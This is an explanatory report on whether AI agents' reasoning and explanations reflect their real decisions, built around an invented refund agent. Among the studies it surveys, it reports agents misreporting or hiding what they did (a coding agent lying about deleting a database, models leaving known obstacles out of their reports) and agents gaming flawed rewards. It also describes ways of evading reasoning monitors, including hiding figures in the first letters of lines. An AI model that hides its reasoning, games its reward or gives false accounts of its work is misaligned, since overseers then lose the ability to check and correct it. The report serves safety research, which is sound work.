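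The refund agent would raise the same problem. Suppose the engineers change "the order is 41 days old" in its reasoning to "the order is 20 days old", and it still refuses the refund. The agent may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have looked back at the order record, which still gives 41 days. The engineers could search the later steps for a correction, or make the agent decide immediately after the edit, before it can write one. Even then, the agent could use the record without saying so. If the engineers changed the record too, they would be testing whether the date matters, not whether the agent uses what it wrote.

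A changed answer is better evidence that the model used its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. If the false date gets the customer her refund, the agent could still have applied the 30-day window so strictly because of her tone.

Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model could in principle hide information in the exact wording of its reasoning, where a reader wouldn't notice it. Testers can check for this by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, the original wording probably carried information that its plain meaning did not.

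### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property called simulatability. They use neither hints nor edits.

Their test uses two models. The first makes a decision and explains it. The second, the predictor, sees the case and the decision and guesses what the first would decide in a slightly different case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *A₀* is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A₁* its accuracy with them, then:

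*gain = A₁ − A₀*

*normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)*

The second formula measures the gain as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, suppose the predictor gets 70 cases out of 100 right without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 0.09 and the largest possible gain is 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A negative result means the explanations made the predictions worse.

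The refund agent's explanation would make some predictions worse. A predictor that read the 30-day reason would expect the agent to approve a similar order only 20 days old, but the agent would refuse if the customer's message was still hostile. The explanation "I refused because your message was hostile" would have led to the right prediction.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets and turned each case into a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two features. Both were real records, because altering a record can produce a medically impossible patient. Five smaller models served as predictors.

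Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations fixed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, with an average normalised gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

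Explanations misled all five predictors in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and about 7% for the most capable ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle would have required the car to go straight both times.

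Models' answers also vary from run to run, which limits how well any explanation can predict them. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored 36%, but even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78%. Randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

A convincing explanation could improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that made the decision. To check for this, the researchers swapped each explanation for one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

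| Model family | Normalised gain with its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations did better than those written by other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the advantage was small. The other models had no access to how the first model reached its decision, yet their explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit on this test, probably because different models weigh the same facts in similar ways.

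The results also come from short descriptions and two-way choices, not from agents that take many steps. They are averages, so a shop that knew its agent's explanations had a normalised gain of 30% still couldn't tell a particular customer whether hers was misleading.

### Is unfaithful reasoning text still useful?

Researchers disagree about what to do with reasoning text that fails these tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues take the sceptical view. They argue that a coherent series of steps doesn't show how a model reached its answer, because the steps may leave out or misrepresent what influenced the answer. Li and colleagues report that roughly a quarter of the papers Barez and colleagues surveyed treated such steps as a way to make a model interpretable, with a higher proportion in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems.

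Other researchers reply that reasoning text can be useful to a monitor even if it is a poor explanation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish text that justifies an answer from text that a model needs to compute one. A model can give any justification for an easy answer. But if a task is too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to put those steps in the text, where a monitor can read them.

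METR made a similar case in August 2025 with a variation on the hint test. It made the hints so complicated that a model couldn't use them without working through them in writing. When models used these hints, their reasoning text nearly always showed it. Much of the unfaithfulness in earlier studies may therefore come from hints so simple that the models didn't need to write about them.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitors which read reasoning text will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend using them alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the ability to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

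*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper, tested this usefulness more broadly, and OpenAI still uses its test suite. In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. Some questions are about whether a planted change influenced the model's answer. Others are about which steps the model took, for example on a maths problem it can solve only with certain theorems. A third group is about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

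The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. If it catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run as cheating would score zero. On these tests, monitors that read reasoning text did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

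The two sides are partly answering different questions. A security team wants to know whether an agent is planning something dangerous, and can act on a suspicious remark without knowing exactly how it affected the agent's next step. A customer who asks why an agent refused her a refund needs to know the actual cause.

The argument from difficult tasks is also little help to her, because a refund agent may not need to reason in writing before it reacts to a rude message. Many decisions that organisations have to explain, such as approving a claim or shortlisting an applicant, could also be easy enough to make without written reasoning.

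### A monitor can fail with the answer in front of it

Even faithful reasoning helps a monitor only if the monitor understands it. Li and colleagues asked three models to find security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

For DeepSeek-14B, the jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by grading every analysis as correct. Across all three models, it identified only four of the 34 incorrect analyses. For example, it unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character, so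 the program reserves enough.

Li and colleagues also had some evidence that DeepSeek-14B's reasoning reflected its internal activity. When they altered activations linked to one of its stated steps, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This evidence is borderline, and they don't claim that it proves the stated reasoning is faithful. The finding that the jury failed doesn't depend on this evidence, because anyone can check a claim about null characters against the code, whatever caused the model to make it.

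They found the opposite combination in the expert-hint test. In all 22 cases they gave it, a monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer would have done as well, since every changed case ended in the hinted option and every unchanged case in the correct one. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning text helped, or that it was faithful.

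Seeing an agent's reasoning text can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning text.

The reasoning may have made the violations sound legitimate. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI hasn't explained the drop or disclosed how many records the comparison covered, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, operators can't assume that more text will help a monitor, and should test it with and without the reasoning.

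Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning text should state which property they mean, which text they examined, and which parts of their argument they tested and which they assumed. Their example is a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to supposed experts. Their results would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed in this way, at least on similar questions, but not showing students the reasoning text as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

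Better monitors may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues agree that newer models will probably do better than their jury, but a better monitor could succeed by checking the final answer, without making the reasoning any more faithful. Once monitors outperform people, agreement with human graders will no longer be enough to validate them. Testers would need another check, such as running the reported security exploit to see whether it works.

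### What developers disclose about current models

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about reasoning text up to mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much reasoning text improves a monitor's performance. They only partly reported how readable and faithful the text is, what share of harmful behaviour monitors miss, and what access outside researchers have to the raw text and the model's design.

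None of the three companies publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman recommend reporting hint, editing and rewording tests together, because each checks for a different failure. The companies define and measure these properties differently, so their results can't show which company's models give the most faithful reasons.

OpenAI has reported the clearest decline. Its GPT-6 Astra system card describes the model as substantially harder to monitor from its reasoning text than earlier models, mostly because Astra writes less reasoning and more often writes little or none. When OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length, the gap closed in several tests but remained in others.

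Astra was also sometimes less candid than GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, but it would leave less evidence for a monitor that looks for admissions of rule-breaking.

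Monitors that were given only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol, but part of this improvement is misleading. In one test, both models hid confidential figures in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods, such as spelling them out in the first letters of lines. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less well, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less likely to hide them.

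Astra also needs its reasoning text less. AISI measured how difficult a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the increase is real, it weakens the argument that models must write down their working on hard tasks, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

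Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their limited control as reassuring. Six months later, AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's tests found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

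Astra can disguise its reasoning, but that doesn't mean it does so in normal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade. But OpenAI gave no such instruction in the tests that found shorter and less informative reasoning, so the instructions can't explain that part of the decline.

Customers see even less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI's monitors do. Through the service available to users, AISI often received no reasoning summaries, and up to 80% were missing in long cyber simulations. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

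According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. They also report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but describes the model's reasoning text as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

More recent work suggests that the decline extends beyond one model. OpenAI researchers studied how well models work without reasoning text and how well they control that text in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

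OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it would not accept further degradation beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were well aligned. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. The new model is also more likely to leave out obstacles it knows about when it reports on its work. A customer would then have to check the trace to discover what went wrong.

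## What happens when agents are required to explain themselves?

The invented shop could respond to the disputed refusal by requiring the refund agent to give a reason for every decision. This may help the shop observe the agent, but it also changes the agent's input and output by adding an instruction to one and new text to the other. If the shop later trains the agent on graded runs, the grader can score the reasons too.

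A careful shop would test the rule before relying on it by running 500 past requests through the agent several times each, with and without the reason field, and comparing the results. If the agent refuses 30% of requests without the field and 22% with it, the field has changed who gets a refund, regardless of how good the reasons are.

The effect also depends on when the agent has to explain itself. It can give a reason before or after it acts, or file a separate report on whether it followed its instructions.

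### Before the action

Requiring an agent to write its reason before it acts can improve the decision. If a shop's policy leaves refund requests after 30 days to the agent's discretion, an agent that has to name the clause barring a refund won't find one, and may reconsider refusing. The software can also hold the refusal until a person or another program has read the reason. When the agent writes the reason, it can draw on the request, the policy and the tool results so far, but it doesn't know how the action will turn out.

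But the agent may have settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a "pre-committed answer". The log would then show the reason before the action, even though the agent wrote the reason after making the decision.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked agents' beliefs and preferred actions as they reasoned through simple grid worlds described in text. The agents' preferences sharpened and their reported uncertainty fell around a commitment point, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in preference. The agents also often had the relevant information but did not act on it. If the refund agent writes that the order is 41 days old, it has probably registered the date, but it may not have used it in its decision.

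### After the action

An agent that explains itself afterwards can draw on the full record of its run, including errors and the final result. This helps it report what happened, but also lets it fit its account to the outcome. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked.

A more recent model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a similar problem. OpenAI cancelled it partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

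A trace can expose an agent's false account of its actions, since the log would normally record something like a database deletion. It is much less useful for exposing a false claim about motive. When the shop asks the refund agent for its reason, the agent can repeat what it told the customer about the 30-day window.

In a compliance report, the agent says whether it followed its instructions, not why it made its decision. For example, the shop might ask, "Did you run the eligibility check before refusing?" The agent has the same information as for any other after-the-fact explanation, but the answer to a specific question is easier to check. A developer can also score the report separately from the work it describes, which is important in training.

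### A reason field is easy to fill

Suppose the shop adds a text field for the reason to the refusal tool, and the software rejects any call that leaves it empty. For the angry customer, the agent could truthfully write "outside the 30-day window", "box opened" or "no guaranteed refund". When a policy leaves a decision to the agent's discretion, the agent can nearly always cite a true fact for either outcome. The manager can conclude from a 100% completion rate only that the software enforces the rule.

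Models have also had more control over their final output than over their reasoning text. In the study that OpenAI published in March 2026, researchers gave models instructions such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, models followed such instructions 0.1% to 36.1% of the time in their reasoning and 37.8% to 69.3% of the time in their output. A reason field is part of the output, so agents can probably shape it fairly easily. The study tested control over wording, not deception. The gap may also have narrowed, since GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on controlling its reasoning.

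The shop can make part of the reason checkable by requiring a pointer to a log entry for every factual claim, as Vineis and colleagues do in their explainer:

| Part of the reason | Pointer | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| The order is 41 days old | Order lookup, call_81c | The entry exists and gives 41 days |
| Guaranteed refunds end after 30 days | Policy text | The policy contains this rule |
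| The request is discretionary | Eligibility check | The result matches |
| The agent should therefore refuse | None | Nothing |

The customer's tone entered the decision at the last row. The shop could narrow this gap by listing the permitted grounds for a discretionary refusal and making the agent cite one. That would rule out some arbitrary refusals, but if an opened box is a permitted ground, the agent could still cite it against angry customers and overlook it for polite ones. Pointers make it harder to invent facts, but an agent can still choose which true facts to cite. To catch this selective citing, the shop has to compare decisions on requests with the same facts.

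### Graders can't see the cause

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and the grader is often another model, known as a reward model. If the grader scores explanations, the agent learns to write explanations that score well.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) showed in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a reward model can give higher scores to responses that hide rule-breaking. They gave a small Llama model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. For each problem, the model wrote up to 16 responses and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell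 from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that openly broke the rule, but it couldn't detect when a response had broken the rule silently.

Some of the gain in accuracy could come from picking better answers, but the result of a test on gender stereotypes is harder to explain away. The model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. Selection by the reward model increased stereotypical answers by 15.7 percentage points, but admissions that the profession played a part rose by only 7 points.

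*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found a similar bias in GPT-4o, which as a grader preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which reasoning model wrote them. GPT-4o is an old model now, but a newer grader that sees only the text would also be unable to check whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns most strongly about medical and legal decisions, where plausible reasoning can lead people to trust a result too much.

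To address this, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model more evidence. They reran each problem without the forbidden solution and added to the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. In their controlled settings, the language model then gave fewer misleading explanations. The shop could use its polite-message test in the same way.

### Flawed rewards also affect ungraded reasoning

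Explanations can become misleading even if nobody grades them. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied rewards that favour something other than what the model is instructed to do. They trained each of three models twice on the same tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one, and neither reward scored the reasoning text.

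In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the models received the flawed reward only for exceeding it. They learned to write up to three times the limit, though their reasoning was still mainly about staying within it. In another, the models had to score two equally good responses and were rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. Across all tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model had exploited the flawed reward. A more capable monitor did slightly better overall, but no better on the Gemini task, because the reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the responses.

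A refund agent could end up in the same position if the shop rewarded it for keeping refunds low but told it to judge each request fairly. It might discuss only the order and the policy in its reasoning while refusing requests more often.

Yan and Hewitt's rewards directly contradicted the instructions, which made them more extreme than most developers would use. But when the researchers removed the word limit from the instructions, so that nothing contradicted the reward, the reasoning text of two of the three models became even less useful to the monitor.

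The researchers also found a partial remedy. Another model compared high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and wrote a description of what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with this description in half the inputs, and taught the models to mention it in their reasoning even when the input didn't include it. The models became much more open about exploiting the reward, and the monitor caught 85% of the exploiting runs instead of 18%. But it also raised more false alarms about models trained on correct rewards, and the rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%.

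### Confessions earn a separate reward

OpenAI researchers tried to reward openness directly in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). As Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Split Personality Training*, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task:

*reward for the answer = how well it does the task*

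*reward for the confession = how honest it is*

Suppose the refund agent skips the eligibility check but still reaches an acceptable decision. If a single score covered both the decision and the report, admitting the skipped check could lower the agent's overall score. With separate scores, the agent keeps its reward for the decision and earns another for admitting that it skipped the check.

Dietz and colleagues report that the method achieved low false negative rates, meaning that the model rarely misbehaved without confessing. A model that confessed to everything would also have a low false negative rate, so this result doesn't rule out false confessions.

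The confession's grader also needs a way to tell whether the confession is honest. The trace can show that the agent skipped an eligibility check, but not whether the customer's tone influenced the decision. The grader might mark down a true admission about tone as unsupported, and so train the agent to leave it out.

### Learning to admit mistakes from 770 examples

Li, Phuong and Tan took a simpler approach and taught GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. Each time, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

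The researchers then tested the model on much longer tasks. It received an ordinary job and a hidden one, which it was told to keep secret. In one task, it arranged conference travel but booked only American Airlines flights, even when they were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

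They scored the answers with a measure called F1. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. After training on a small, unrelated set of examples, the model scored 0.98 and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

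The training made the model honest about its hidden objectives, but the researchers found no significant change in how often it completed them or evaded a monitor. The model admitted to having an objective whether or not it had carried it out. The objective was written in its instructions, so the model could report it without any insight into the causes of its decisions. The refund agent can't do the same with tone because its instructions don't mention it.

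### A reviewer inside the same model

Dietz and colleagues tested whether a model could report influences that weren't in its input. They started with a Llama model trained to exploit invented preferences of its reward model, such as one for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. With the adapter on, the model reviewed the answer it had just given.

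The adapter is off while the model does its normal work, and the software deletes each review before the conversation continues. Training the reviewer therefore can't change how the model behaves. OpenAI's confession training doesn't have this separation, because it updates the same weights that produce the main answer.

The best version of the reviewer caught 96.6% of the responses that exploited an invented preference and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the adapter, the model reported none of the exploiting responses. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses caught 46.1%, presumably because some of them looked odd. The reviewer sometimes named the exploited preference, so it seems to have used knowledge that another model couldn't get from the text.

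The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four prompts, so these figures may be a little high. The invented preferences are also easy to put into words, whereas the refund agent may have picked up its reaction to rude messages from thousands of examples without learning a rule that a reviewer could state.

### Keeping reasoning text away from graders

Developers could also grade the reasoning text, but penalising what models write there can hide misconduct without removing it. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of a model after training.

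OpenAI already had a policy against grading reasoning text, but accidentally broke it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders had seen the reasoning text in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the evidence before publication and mostly agreed. But it pointed out that a small effect could matter without changing the overall monitorability score. For example, a model might stop mentioning a worrying goal it had previously mentioned in one affected run out of a thousand. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate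 processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to protect it, because rewards for the model's output can also change what it writes in its reasoning, as Redwood Research notes. The March 2026 study found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut models' control over their reasoning text more than tenfold, but OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can increase that control. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which should at least reveal a large decline.

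The guideline also doesn't protect a reason field, which graders normally score as part of the output. To keep the scores from shaping the field, the shop would have to remove it before graders read the rest.

### When is a required reason worth having?

The best argument for requiring reports is that agents can recognise many of their own errors. An agent that skipped a check or followed a hidden instruction may have all the information it needs to report this, and the experiments suggest that fairly modest training can get it to do so. Asking the agent also takes little effort compared with having people read thousands of traces.

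The argument against is that an agent whose explanations affect its score will learn to satisfy whoever grades them, including people. If the shop trains its agent on customers' ratings of refusal messages, the refusals will probably become more convincing, whether or not the reasons are true.

The favourable results come mostly from reports on specific misconduct, where the researchers knew the truth and rewarded honesty. The worrying ones come from rewards that did not depend on honesty. A general demand for "a reason" is closer to the second situation, because a busy manager can judge whether a reason sounds right but not whether it caused the decision. The shop would do better to ask about particular rules, require pointers for factual claims, and make sure an admission never reduces the agent's reward. If the law requires the shop to explain refusals, it can still keep those explanations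 out of training.

None of this would necessarily reveal the problem with the angry customer, because an agent with no information about the effect of her tone could honestly answer that her tone made no difference.

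## How reliable is a second agent that explains the first from its records?

The shop could use a second agent to explain the refund agent's refusals. This explainer agent would have no decisions of its own to defend, and it could read thousands of traces that the staff don't have time to read. But it would have only the records to work from, and it would probably be a language model with some of the refund agent's weaknesses.

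The easiest way to build an explainer agent is to paste a trace into a model and ask what happened and why. In September 2026, Vineis and colleagues compared this with a staged method, in which a model proposes entries for a report and fixed rules determine which ones to keep.

### From a trace to a report

Their explainer works in six stages:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and marks each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
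2. A model splits the user's goal into small requirements, such as finding out how old the order is.
3. At each step, a model proposes entries for each requirement. A "commitment" means that the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. "Evidence" is anything in the trace that settles it. Every entry needs a pointer to a specific item in the trace.
4. Fixed rules discard entries whose pointers lead to nothing, or to the wrong sort of item. An optional check also requires the cited text to establish the point.
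5. Fixed rules compare the commitments with the evidence and label any mismatch.
6. A model turns the finished report into a short narrative, and its instructions allow it to mention only what the report contains.

The label in stage 5 depends on three yes-or-no questions. Does the agent act as if the requirement is settled? Does anything the agent wrote support that? Does anything its tools returned support it? The answers give eight possible labels. Five of them would apply like this to the question of whether the headphones' box had been opened:

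| What the trace shows | Label |
|---|---|
| The order lookup gives "box opened", and the agent relies on it | Externally grounded |
| The agent wrote "box opened" in its reasoning and relies on it, but no tool result confirms it | Self grounded |
| The agent relies on the box being open, but nothing in the trace supports this | Ungrounded |
| The order lookup gives "box opened", but the agent acts as if it doesn't know | Missed external evidence |
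| Nothing settles the question, and the agent treats it as open | Genuine gap |

Vineis and colleagues count "self grounded" as a match between behaviour and evidence. An agent can therefore support a claim just by having written it earlier, so the shop would benefit from reviewing those entries by hand.

### How accurate were the reports?

The researchers tested the explainer on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. The two agents they built each answered 116 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 100 from the HotpotQA benchmark. The other 116 traces came from an agent that a different team had run on the same GAIA questions.

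The explainer produced a report and a narrative for each of the 548 traces. When the researchers instead asked the same model directly for a narrative, it failed on 99 of them, even with up to 20 attempts per trace. Some traces were too long for the free service the researchers used.

To measure accuracy, a person read 32 of the traces, covering 12 questions, and filled in the same kind of report by hand without relying on the generated ones. The researchers then calculated:

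*fidelity = requirements the generated report gets right ÷ requirements in the human report*

Both numbers were added up over all the steps. The staged explainer scored 0.816. The same model scored 0.061 when asked to fill in the whole report at once, and 74% of those reports scored zero.

The gap is large, but the researchers designed the metric themselves, and it is very strict. A single wrong label or pointer makes a requirement count as wrong at that step, so a report with one small error in every entry would score zero even if most of its details were right. A score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the content was false. The result is good evidence that a model fills in this kind of report much better in stages, but weaker evidence about how well it interprets a trace.

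The explainer also did better on the researchers' own agents, scoring 0.904 and 0.842, than on another team's agent, where it scored 0.644. A shop that bought an explainer for an existing agent would be closer to the second case. But the 0.644 score comes from only eight traces, which consisted mainly of the agent's reasoning and had no explicit calls to outside tools.

### The AI judge approved narratives that people rejected

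Human evaluators also rated the narratives and considered 97% of those from the full method satisfactory overall, but only 31% of those from direct prompting. They judged 46% of the directly prompted narratives unfaithful to the trace, although they thought 73% covered the essential information, so many were plausible but unfaithful.

People couldn't rate narratives for all 548 traces, so the researchers used another model, Muse Spark 1.2, as a judge. On the 23 directly prompted narratives that both rated, the judge approved 83% for overall quality, while the humans approved 22%. The judge rejected three of the 18 narratives that the humans rejected.

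The judge was most lenient about the content of these narratives, and rated all 23 as complete. It was slightly stricter than the humans about writing quality, so smooth writing doesn't seem to explain this leniency.

The judge was more useful when it had the staged explainer's report for each trace. With the reports, it identified 14 of the 16 narratives that humans had found unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 that humans had accepted. That could be a reasonable trade-off for an organization that wants to know which explanations a person should review, but the judge's approval alone would be very weak evidence that a narrative is faithful.

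Faults in the source also carry over into the narrative. When the researchers gave their narrator the reports from direct prompting, humans judged 90% of the resulting narratives faithful to those reports, but only 48% of them complete. *TraceSIR* (2026), which describes another system that turns traces into reports, similarly warns that the quality of the system's analyses may depend on the underlying models.

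### What would the explainer write about the angry customer?

Vineis and colleagues claim only that their explanations are faithful to the agent's logged trace. The explainer doesn't assess whether the agent's answer was correct, and it can't use anything the log omits.

For the disputed refund, the explainer agent would probably report no problems. The tools established the customer's identity, the order's age and the policy, and the first agent acted on all three. The narrative would repeat that the purchase was outside the 30-day window. The trace also contains the customer's angry message, but her goal was a refund, so no requirement would cover her tone and no label would flag it.

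*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each intention in an agent's reasoning text to the action and tool result that followed. This would reveal when an agent said it would check the order and never did, but not when it checked the order and refused for another reason.

They also had GPT-5 read 50 traces of an airline service agent and flag faults such as losing track of the facts of a booking. It flagged that fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They describe the fault as reducing the chance of success by 49%, but difficult requests could cause both the fault and the failure. Their percentages fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but their results table gives 22 and 28.

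### Can a model find the step that went wrong?

When a run fails, people usually want to know where it went wrong. Researchers can test an explainer on this by comparing its answer with human labels. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors by step and type. The best model at the time scored 11%.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, repeated the test in October 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared a single pass over the trace, an earlier AI judge called Gandalf and their own system, Sauron, which checks each claim against its source. The scores below are the share of marked errors for which each method found the right step and named the right type:

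| Method | Question answering (GAIA) | Coding (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gandalf | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Single pass | 0.22 | 0.04 |

By this measure, even Sauron missed more than half of the errors in question answering and 90% of those in coding. It scored higher when it only had to find the right step, with 0.73 in question answering and 0.43 in coding.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report much higher scores of 0.616 and 0.638 for a system from their company, Deepchecks. These scores aren't comparable with Sanayei and colleagues' because they measure the share of *reported* errors that match a marked one. If a trace has five marked errors and a system correctly reports one of them and nothing else, it scores 1.0 by this measure and 0.2 by Sanayei and colleagues'.

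Some of the low scores may also reflect poor labels. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which an agent kept making the same faulty tool call. The annotators placed the error at the tool's step for some of the calls and at the model's step for others, so an explainer that answered consistently would be marked wrong on some of them. The error types overlap too, since both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" can describe an agent that skipped a planned search.

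The other main benchmark, Who&When, covers failures by teams of agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that it contains 184 logs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from a hand-built system. People labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The usual score is step-level accuracy, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines as the proportion of failed runs for which a method picks the labelled step.

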